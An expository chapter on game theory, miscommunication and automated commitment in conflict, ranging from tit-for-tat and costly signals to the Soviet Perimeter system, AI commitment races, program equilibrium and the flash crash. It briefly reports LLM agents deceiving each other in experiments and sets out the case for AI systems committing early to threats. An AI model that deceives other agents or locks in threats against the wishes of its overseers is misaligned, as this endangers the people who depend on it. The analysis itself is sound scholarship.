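In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. In computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, a simple strategy called *tit-for-tat* did well. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes cooperate for ever and each earn 3 points a round.

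A single mistake changes this. Here South's captain means to cooperate in round 2 but steers too close.

| Round | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects |

Each side punishes the other for its last punishment, so they take turns defecting and their average drops to 2.5 points per round. Only a second mistake can end this pattern. If the side about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the side about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect every round and earn 1 point each until another mistake returns them to taking turns.

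When mistakes are rare, the two players move among these patterns one mistake at a time. A mistake during peace or mutual defection always leads to alternation, and a mistake during alternation is equally likely to lead to peace or to mutual defection. In the long run they therefore spend a quarter of the time at peace, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection:

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

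This is no better than the average for two players who toss a coin every round, a comparison made in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*. The result is the same for any small error rate, because halving the rate doubles the length of both peaceful periods and feuds. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

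The long run may take a long time to arrive, however. If each side makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average. Patrols that meet once a week would take nearly ten years to reach it, and in that time officers could notice the danger and change the rules. Two programs that exchange moves every two seconds would reach it in about 17 minutes.

### Generous and contrite strategies

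Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. *Generous tit-for-tat* cooperates after cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection, at random. If each side forgives one defection in three, a mistake leads to an average of two retaliations before one side forgives. Each mistake then lowers payoffs only slightly and temporarily, and the long-run average payoff approaches 3 as mistakes become rarer.

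A player who forgives can be exploited. If a generous player forgives defections with probability *q*, a rival who always defects earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, or an average of 1 + 4*q* per round. This is less than the 3 points per round from steady cooperation as long as *q* is below one half.

The limit on *q* is tighter for a cheat who defects once and cooperates in the next round. Defecting gains him 2 points over cooperation, but the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and retaliation takes 3 points from him. He gains nothing on average if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be no higher than one third. At that level, the cheat breaks even and a permanent defector averages 2.33 points per round. The generous player averages 0.67 against a permanent defector, while strict tit-for-tat would earn 1.

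*Contrite tit-for-tat* avoids this drawback because a player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment. If South defects by accident, North retaliates once, South does not retaliate in turn, and both return to cooperation. A third strategy, *win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. The table compares all four strategies.

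| Strategy on both sides | After one mistaken defection | Long-run average for a rival who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating retaliation until another mistake | 1 |
| Generous, forgiving one time in three | Two retaliations on average, then cooperation | 2.33 |
| Contrite | One retaliation, then cooperation | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 3 |

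Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these approaches using tournaments, simulations and theory. They found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to mistakes, while contrition worked better among players who had. Pavlov was not robust, which is unsurprising because a permanent defector does well against it.

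Contrition has a serious weakness in a crisis because it depends on a player knowing that it broke the rules. If South keeps its distance but North's radar wrongly shows a close approach, North retaliates and thinks itself justified. South sees an unprovoked attack, waits for North to show contrition, and retaliates. North sees this as a second offence, and the feud continues as it would under ordinary tit-for-tat, although both players follow the contrite strategy. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) makes clear that the strategy needs shared information about who is in good standing.

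Communication can supply that information. If North and South compare their radar tracks after an incident, they may be able to agree on who was at fault, and the side at fault can then accept the blame. The naval officers who met under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to review such encounters had an opportunity to do this. A generous side does not need such an agreement, because it forgives offences whether they are real or imagined.

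Having several rivals makes the right amount of generosity harder to find. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, a player's experience with one partner can affect how it treats another. The more often this happened, or the more partners players had, the less generous a strategy had to be to resist a player that always defected. A government that blames one neighbour for another's cyberattack has a similar problem.

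All these strategies assume that the players survive each round and that retaliation is no worse than the offence. Both assumptions are reasonable for close passes between ships and for many minor cyberattacks. They fail for a nuclear strike, and they become doubtful once each side answers with a little more force than it received. Random forgiveness is also a strange policy for a government, which would have to explain to its public why it let a particular attack go unanswered.

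### How a conflict can end because errors are common

Tit-for-tat players respond to a defection without considering why the other side defected. *Cycles of Conflict* (2014), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models players who do consider the reason. Members of two groups take turns acting. Each group is either normal, meaning it prefers to cooperate if the other side will, or hostile, meaning it always behaves badly. Each player sees only a signal of the other group's latest act, and a good act sometimes looks bad. Players know how long the interaction has been going on but not what happened earlier.

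A player who sees a bad sign early on has good reason to suspect hostility, so he behaves badly. The next player on the other side sees this and does the same, so one misreading can start a conflict between two groups that both want peace.

As time passes, a bad sign becomes weaker evidence. After many turns, somebody has probably misread something, and a conflict between two normal groups would look just like a conflict with a hostile one. Let *m* be the initial chance that the other group is hostile and *e* the chance that a good act looks bad. After *t* turns, the chance that the group is hostile, given a bad sign, is

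m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − (1 − e)^t)).

If the initial chance of hostility is 10 per cent and one good act in 20 looks bad, the results are as follows.

| Turns so far | Chance that the other group is hostile, given a bad sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 12 | 19% |

Suppose normal players will risk cooperating once this chance falls below 20 per cent. The player at turn 12 then cooperates whatever signal he has seen. If the other group is normal and reads his act correctly, the conflict ends and the count starts again. Peace lasts until the next misreading. The conflict ends because the players know that misreadings happen, even though nobody discovers that one happened in this case.

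In this example, clearer perception does not reduce conflict. Two normal groups spend about 23 per cent of their turns in conflict when one good act in 20 looks bad, and about 24 per cent when only one in 100 does. Misreadings are rarer in the second case, but each bad sign is more convincing, so a player waits until turn 59 to try cooperation. As with tit-for-tat, rarer errors make both peace and conflict last longer.

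The model depends heavily on its players not knowing the past. Governments have archives, and software can record every sensor reading and command. If North and South could both trust such records, they might find the original mistake at once instead of waiting twelve turns. Records that each side keeps secret, or suspects the other of altering, would help much less. The model also assumes that the groups survive a long conflict and can try again, so it suits a border dispute better than a nuclear crisis.

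### Why a perfect channel may carry nothing believable

In the electronic mail game, the computers reported the truth automatically, and South had no reason to interfere. If the table instead gave South 3 points for staying on alert while North stood down, South would want to report an error whatever its investigators had found. North would know this and ignore the report, even if every message arrived.

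The political scientist James Fearon made this problem central to the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and they could find it if they could describe their strength and resolve honestly. But Fearon argued that each side has reasons to lie, because a government that seems stronger or more determined than it is can get better terms.

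In this example, North and South dispute revenue from the strait, worth 1 in total. North would win a war with probability 0.6. South knows this but does not know what war would cost North. If North is resolute, war would cost it 0.05, so it will accept any share above 0.55. If North is reluctant, war would cost it 0.25, so it will accept any share above 0.35. War would cost South 0.1, leaving it an expected 0.3.

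South can make one offer. Offering North a share of just over 0.55 guarantees peace and leaves South about 0.45. Offering just over 0.35 leaves South about 0.65 if North is reluctant but leads to war, which is worth 0.3 to South, if North is resolute. If South thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that North is resolute, the low offer has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.55, which is better than 0.45. South therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

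A resolute North would like to warn South, and South would raise its offer if it believed the warning. But a reluctant North would send the same warning to get 0.55 instead of 0.35. South therefore learns nothing from the warning, and a faster or more secure hotline would not change that. A government could reveal its war plans to prove its strength, but this would also help its rival defeat them.

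This limits what Schelling's players could achieve by checking each other's understanding, and it is one reason for the disbelief that Jervis found so often. Communication can still help when rivals want the same outcome and only need to coordinate, as when two ships must decide which side to pass on, because they then have little reason to lie. A recipient can also check some claims independently. Norway's notice of a research rocket, for example, would have been easy to check against the time and place of the launch.

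Where a rival does have a reason to lie, a *costly signal* can help. This is an act involving a loss that an honest government would accept and a dishonest one would not. Suppose South says it is not preparing an attack, and being believed is worth 5 points to it whether or not this is true. It offers to pull its strike aircraft back from the coast. An honest South would lose 1 point in training, while an attacker would lose 10 because it would give up the chance of surprise. Only an honest South would withdraw the aircraft, so North can believe the signal. If South lost 1 point in either case, an attacker would withdraw them too, and North would learn nothing. The size of the loss therefore matters less than whether it is greater for a liar.

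Fearon's later paper *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways of making a threat believable. A government can *sink costs*, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or *tie its hands*, for example by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to withdraw. Tying its hands does a government little harm if the rival gives way but makes retreat harder if the rival does not, and when both sides do it they can commit themselves to incompatible positions. Mobilisation has a different drawback in a crisis full of false alarms, because it looks like preparation for the attack the rival fears.

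A costly signal also has to arrive in time, and the rival has to see it and understand why it is costly. Pulling aircraft back takes hours, and North may need satellite images to confirm it. Such a signal could calm a dispute that lasts for days, but in a ten-minute false alarm it would have to be in place already, for example through an agreement to keep the aircraft out of range at all times.

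## Threats and promises carried out by machines, 1960 to 2025

A government can make a threat believable before a crisis begins by assigning it to a machine that nobody can switch off. Many nuclear threats are otherwise hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the country that made them, so a rival may expect that country's leaders to relent.

Political scientists compare such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar contest between two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each can send troops to claim it or only defend its existing border. The table gives their payoffs, with South's first.

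| | North claims | North holds back |
|---|---|---|
| South claims | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| South holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If North knows that South cannot withdraw its claim, North can fight and get −3 or hold back and get 0. North holds back, and South gets 2. If North learns of South's commitment only after sending its own troops, the commitment causes a war.

The machine may also start a war by mistake. If both countries would otherwise hold back and get 1 point each, a machine that wins South the desert is worth having only when the chance of such a mistake is below one in five. If South lost 1,000 points in a war instead of 3, the chance would have to be below about one in 1,000.

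Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, imagined the extreme case of an automated threat in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine was a computer, linked to sensors across the United States, that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn thought it might deter better than any real weapon, but he rejected it because one failure would kill everyone and nobody could limit the damage. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built such a machine but not yet announced it, so it cannot deter a rogue American general from ordering an attack.

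### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation, was also known as "Dead Hand". Bruce Blair revealed it in a newspaper article after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a test on 13 November 1984:

1. The general staff sent a radio station near Moscow part of the codes for unlocking missiles, which allowed the station to act alone.
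2. The station sent a launch order to a rocket that carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead.
3. The rocket flew within range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order.
4. One of those missiles fired itself at a test area in Kamchatka.

In a war, the station would have acted only if it had lost contact with the general staff and its instruments had detected nuclear explosions nearby. The rockets would then have flown over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, launching missiles without help from local crews.

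Accounts differ on how much people had to do to operate Perimeter. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers in a deep bunker were to launch the command rockets. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that the system transferred launch authority to an official in a bunker, which suggests that he could have refused. Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic, but it is unclear how much freedom its crew had.

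Perimeter was also safer than launch on warning in one respect, because a false radar alarm could not set it off by itself. Valery Yarynich, who helped to build it, and another Russian, Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* magazine that its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. If retaliation was certain, leaders did not have to fire early for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads". Their account is plausible, though people who build such a weapon have reason to describe it favorably.

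Soviet officials may have kept Perimeter secret partly because it was meant to calm their own leaders, which did not require foreigners to know about it. They were secretive about nuclear command in any case, and publishing details would have shown an attacker which radio stations to destroy. But Perimeter could not deter Americans who did not know about it. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test, but the test at first seemed unremarkable. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

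The United States relied more on people. According to Blair, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

### A proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president no more than six minutes to decide how to respond. They suggested that the president choose in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons.

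They also discussed pre-emptive attack, putting rivals under similar time pressure, and forces better able to survive a first strike. They conceded that AI was "no panacea" and said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions. They renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024).

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat had been exaggerated. On a long flight, Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Submarines near the coast have threatened Washington with cruise missiles for decades. American missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed instructions for submarine captains. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, warned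 that removing people from the decision might lead to an accidental launch.

O'Brien also doubted that software could handle missing and false data in a real crisis. AI systems handle ambiguity much better now than in 2019, but an enemy can still destroy their sensors or feed them false signals. If the response to an apparent attack were automatic, any false alarm that the software misclassified as an attack would lead to a nuclear launch.

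### Would an automated threat work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people in a threatened country respond. Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In the ordinary version, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the automated version, AI will launch the weapon as soon as Russia's warning systems detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his orders.

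The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. The second survey dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), gives the MPs' average answers. The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary one.

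| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | Support for defiance 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

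The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The 9-point effect is modest, a net change of about ten people in a sample of 117.

Such answers are useful but limited evidence about leaders. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experiments and found that more than 98 per cent of effects had the same direction among elites and the public, and almost 90 per cent were of similar size. But other researchers have found large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions. Public opinion may also influence officials. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) reports that strong public support made British parliamentarians and British and American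 officials more willing to endorse nuclear first use against countries without nuclear weapons.

The MPs answered a questionnaire without advisers, secret intelligence or responsibility for the result. The scenario also left no doubt that the machine was switched on. In a real crisis, that would probably be the most important doubt, because a government could claim to have activated a machine while keeping an override. The surveys therefore show that automation might strengthen a threat that people already accept as real, but they don't show how a government would convince a rival that the threat was real.

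In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Singer notes. Britain and France have also publicly committed to human control, but Russia has not made a similar pledge.

### When two commitments cross

Even a fully believable commitment can fail if both sides make one before hearing of the other's. Suppose North and South each pick a moment independently and uniformly at random within a window of length *T*. Unless a side has already heard of the other's commitment by its chosen moment, it then commits to claiming the desert. News takes time *d* to arrive, never gets lost, and convinces its recipient at once. Neither side can withdraw its commitment.

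The commitments collide if the two moments are less than *d* apart. Draw a square with South's moment along one side and North's along the other. The safe combinations form two triangles in opposite corners, which together would make a smaller square with sides *T* − *d*. The chance of a collision is therefore

1 − (1 − d/T)² = 2d/T − (d/T)²,

provided that *d* is no longer than *T*. If it is longer, a collision is certain.

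| Window for committing | News takes 10 minutes | News takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 31% | 3% |
| 6 minutes | 100% | 31% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 75% |

Within a one-hour window, a link ten times faster cuts the risk from 31 to 3 per cent. But the risk depends only on the ratio of delay to window, so it returns to 31 per cent if the faster link leads both sides to commit within six minutes. If they commit within two minutes, the risk is more than twice that.

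North and South have a reason to commit early. If North commits at a random moment in the hour and South commits at the start, South's average payoff is 2 − 5*d*/*T*. With a ten-minute delay, that is about 1.2, compared with about −0.2 if South also commits at a random moment. With a one-minute delay, the figures are about 1.9 and 0.9. The faster link also makes an early commitment safer for South, since its chance of a collision falls from 17 to 2 per cent.

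North can make the same calculation. If both commit at the start, even the fastest link cannot prevent a fight, and each gets −3. A side that expects this will sometimes hold back, so a fight is not inevitable. If both must choose simultaneously, the game has a solution in which each claims the desert with probability one in four, so they fight one time in 16.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) applied this worry to advanced AI in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them, so each gains by committing before the other does. The advantage depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose, and that agent need not be the one that commits later.

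In one example, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying such a commitment takes time, both may make one before either sees the other's.

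Kokotajlo argued that even an intelligent agent may commit before it understands the danger, because hurrying leaves it less time to learn and think. He also thought software could commit more firmly than people, because a change of code may be enough. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* objected that a smart agent could adopt a policy that made threats against it unprofitable. The reply was that a rival might already have committed, believing the agent would follow some other policy.

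The argument shows a real incentive but not how often agents would act on it. Governments and companies usually deal with each other repeatedly, so the harm from a reputation for reckless threats can outweigh the gain from one victory. Many also keep the power to overrule their software, which makes its commitments less binding. Kokotajlo himself was not certain that the problem was big.

### Conditional commitments and shared code

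A side can commit itself without demanding victory. South might promise to keep its troops at home as long as North does the same. Each side must then be able to check that the rule binds the other and that the other's troops have not moved. Either may refuse because a precise rule would show its rival which hostile acts would go unanswered. Conditional promises can also be circular, so that neither side acts because each is waiting for the other to act first.

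In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution called *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit this rule: "If your program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." With the payoffs used earlier for naval patrols, two players who submit this rule earn 3 each. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

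The rule of cooperating only with an identical program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same logic would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a sturdier program. With a small probability, this program cooperates without checking. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without checking and the rest copy it. If the probability is 5 per cent, this takes 20 steps on average.

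The players must verify the whole program, that it is in control, and that it will stay unchanged. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a player may hide part of its code or modify it after inspection. A digital signature can identify a program's owner but cannot show that the program is running. Inspecting an AI agent built on a language model is harder, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers as well as its instructions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that such agents both cooperated and deceived in experiments where they could read each other's programs.

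Governments have good reasons to refuse such an inspection. A rival who could run a copy of South's software might find the smallest offer it would accept, or false data that would make it retreat. Disclosure can also help an aggressor by making aggressive commitments easier to believe. Each side could agree to reveal information only if the other did too, but this would not protect a government whose software had a serious flaw.

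### Keeping the contest but removing the war

North and South might agree to toss a coin for the desert. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) that each side may expect to do better without the coin toss, or pretend to in order to gain an advantage.

Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for agreements that would work without settling who would have won. They call such an agreement a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves no player worse off however they would have played the original game. In their example, each government leaves the decision about a disputed desert to a representative. Both governments instruct their representatives to send no troops, but to treat conflicting claims as if they were as bad as war.

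The representatives then face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. If South would have won the desert, it still does. If both representatives would have sent troops and fought, they now make competing claims without troops, and each government really gets 1 instead of −3.

Each government must verify that the other has kept its troops at home and that the other's representative really dreads the harmless clash. If South's representative secretly did not mind the clash, he could claim the desert every time. A program's goals might be open to inspection, but in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) doubt that anyone could verify the goals of people who decide for themselves. Governments may also refuse to let a rival examine how their representatives weigh war against concessions.

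Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose commitments that others can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and each would lose 10 points if both sent their navies. Under the proposal, each country writes its choice on paper and both reveal them together. If both have chosen to send their navies, a public lottery gives a five-in-eight chance of war and a three-in-eight chance of joint control, for an average of −5.5 points each. This doesn't require inspecting either country's goals, but somebody must punish a country that ignores the result. Courts can do this more easily for companies than for hostile states.

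The countries must also be willing to fight if the lottery selects war. If both expected to call off the war, the clash on paper would no longer deter them, and each would have more reason to choose its navy. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees a similar problem with safe Pareto improvements in general, because making conflict less harmful may tempt an agent to demand more. A rival would therefore want proof of what the agent would have demanded without the agreement, which governments usually guard closely in a negotiation.

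## From the 2010 flash crash to the idea of a flash war

People who worry about automated war often start from a stock-market crash, because competing trading firms see their automated systems react to each other every day, while rival governments have had few chances to see theirs do so. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the *flash crash*, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and rebounded almost as fast. By analogy, a *flash war* would be a conflict in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can intervene.

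### One order and many algorithms

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Their final findings, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), start with a mutual fund company that wanted protection against falling share prices. It decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that sold an amount equal to 9 per cent of all trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.

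| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders, whose software trades many times a second, are among the buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders sell to reduce their holdings, and the E-Mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's software automatically halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
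| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are trading at normal prices again |

The program's designers used trading volume to measure how much selling the market could absorb. That usually works, but on 6 May much of the volume came from the same contracts passing rapidly among a few firms. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900. If fast traders pass those contracts around until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new investor wants to buy. On the day, the program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

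The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading because prices looked wrong, which left few buyers. Some orders were filled at quotes that nobody had meant to use, as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The five-second halt gave buyers time to return. The fund's program kept selling for several minutes afterwards, so the recovery did not depend on stopping it. The timing makes the halt a likely cause of the recovery, though prices might have risen anyway once they were low enough.

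The importance of the fund's order is still disputed. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, one trading firm objected that the E-Mini had risen during its own trade. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders had not changed how they traded as prices fell, which suggests that their ordinary behaviour was enough to worsen the fall. In 2015 American prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, though many economists doubt that he was the main cause of the crash. Even with records of every trade, investigators needed almost five months to produce their account.

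### Trading halts after the crash

Some exchanges had slowed trading on 6 May, but not together. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, the regulators at first suspected that this had made the crash worse. When a share moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading to give buyers time to arrive, but orders could go to other exchanges that were still trading at full speed.

Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro (2010), told senators that the exchanges were working on a common rule for pausing trading in individual shares. The SEC approved the rule in June. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that every American exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

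Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands. Traders cannot buy or sell a share outside a band around its recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent.

These halts have limits. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges stopped trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to value funds that held the halted shares. In March 2020 the whole market stopped four times, but the pandemic had given investors a real reason to sell, and prices kept falling for weeks. A pause gives people time to discover a mistake but does not resolve a real dispute.

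### How the argument moved from markets to weapons

*When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Defense One, 2015) had already drawn lessons from the flash crash by April 2015, when governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre did most to popularise the comparison, in his book *Army of None* and in a 2018 Foreign Policy article, where he pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

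*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) applies the idea to an imagined crisis in which two swarms of armed drones watch each other at close range. Each side would fear losing its swarm if it waited, so a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off an exchange of fire. Rivals do not test their weapons together, so no test would have shown how the two swarms interact. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) likewise considered interactions between deployed systems the greatest risk of military AI, because nobody could model them.

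In 2019, the political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the argument to the Cuban missile crisis. He imagined Kennedy programming his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the quarantine line. This might have made the threat more believable, but Kennedy would have given up control over how his navy handled an ambiguous encounter. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the concern to whole defence systems, where one error could start a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks.

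Put together, these arguments describe the following sequence:

1. Two rivals place automated systems within reach of each other and allow them to respond without human approval.
2. One system malfunctions or misreads a harmless event, and attacks.
3. The other system correctly detects an attack and fires back.
4. The first system now detects a real attack, so better sensors no longer stop the exchange.
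5. More systems join in before anyone can explain the original error, because the reaction time is shorter than the correction time.
6. People take over after both sides have suffered losses, which give them reasons of their own to retaliate.

The number of systems in range affects whether the exchange grows. Suppose each side has 20 armed drones nearby, and each drone has a 4 per cent chance of answering any hostile act it detects. One act then provokes 0.8 replies on average, so a single mistake leads to an average of about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 hostile acts in all. If the chance is 6 per cent, each act provokes 1.2 replies on average. About two in three mistakes still die out by chance, but the rest start exchanges that grow until the drones run out of ammunition or somebody stops them. A small change in a firing rule, or a few more drones, could make an incident keep growing when it would otherwise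 have died out.

### How far the comparison holds

The most important differences between stock markets and military conflicts make a flash war harder to stop than a flash crash.

| | Stock exchange | Rival militaries |
|---|---|---|
| Referee | The exchange matches and records every trade | Each side has its own records and reasons to hide them |
| Clock | The exchange's clock puts the trades in order | The sides may disagree about who acted first |
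| Reversing harm | The exchange can cancel trades | Nobody can bring back the dead |
| Halting | The exchange can stop everyone at once | Nobody can order both sides to stop |

The five-second halt put no trader at a disadvantage because it applied to everyone in the E-Mini market. If only one navy switched off its defences, it would be exposed while it waited, more like the New York exchange, which slowed down while its competitors kept trading. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless sees circuit breakers as a promising model for military AI. A government could limit how many times its own systems may fire before a person has to approve more, but it would have to weigh that limit against the danger of a real attack.

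Very low prices also attract buyers, which helps stop a market crash. Destroying a ship gives no one a similar reason to calm down, though fear of a wider war may restrain the people in charge.

Other differences make a flash war less likely to start. Firms build trading programs to trade all day, whereas most weapons go months or years without being fired. A missile flying at about the speed of sound takes five minutes to travel 100 kilometres, and a ship carries a limited number. Commanders also have stronger reasons than traders to restrict software that can kill people. The comparison fits cyberattacks and electronic jamming best, because they can happen in fractions of a second and cost little to repeat. It also fits missile defences that respond to a launch without waiting for impact.

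### What happened in RAND's wargame

In the wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, players acted out a future crisis in East Asia. China was the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed. The table follows an account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation.

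| Move | Automation and outcome |
|---|---|
| After China says it will impose its will on the region, the United States launches a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier | The attack disconnects the carrier from China's central AI adviser, with little effect because the ship is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold a large naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands | Their ships' missile defences are fully autonomous, but China only watches |
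| China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | China's AI directs the move, which puzzles the Americans and fails |
| China starts unrestricted submarine operations and stops Japanese civilian ships from leaving port | China uses AI and ship-based drones, and an uncrewed cargo ship sinks |
| The United States and Japan send anti-submarine forces | China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft |
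| The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine | These are the first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets withdraw with casualties, and China declares victory |

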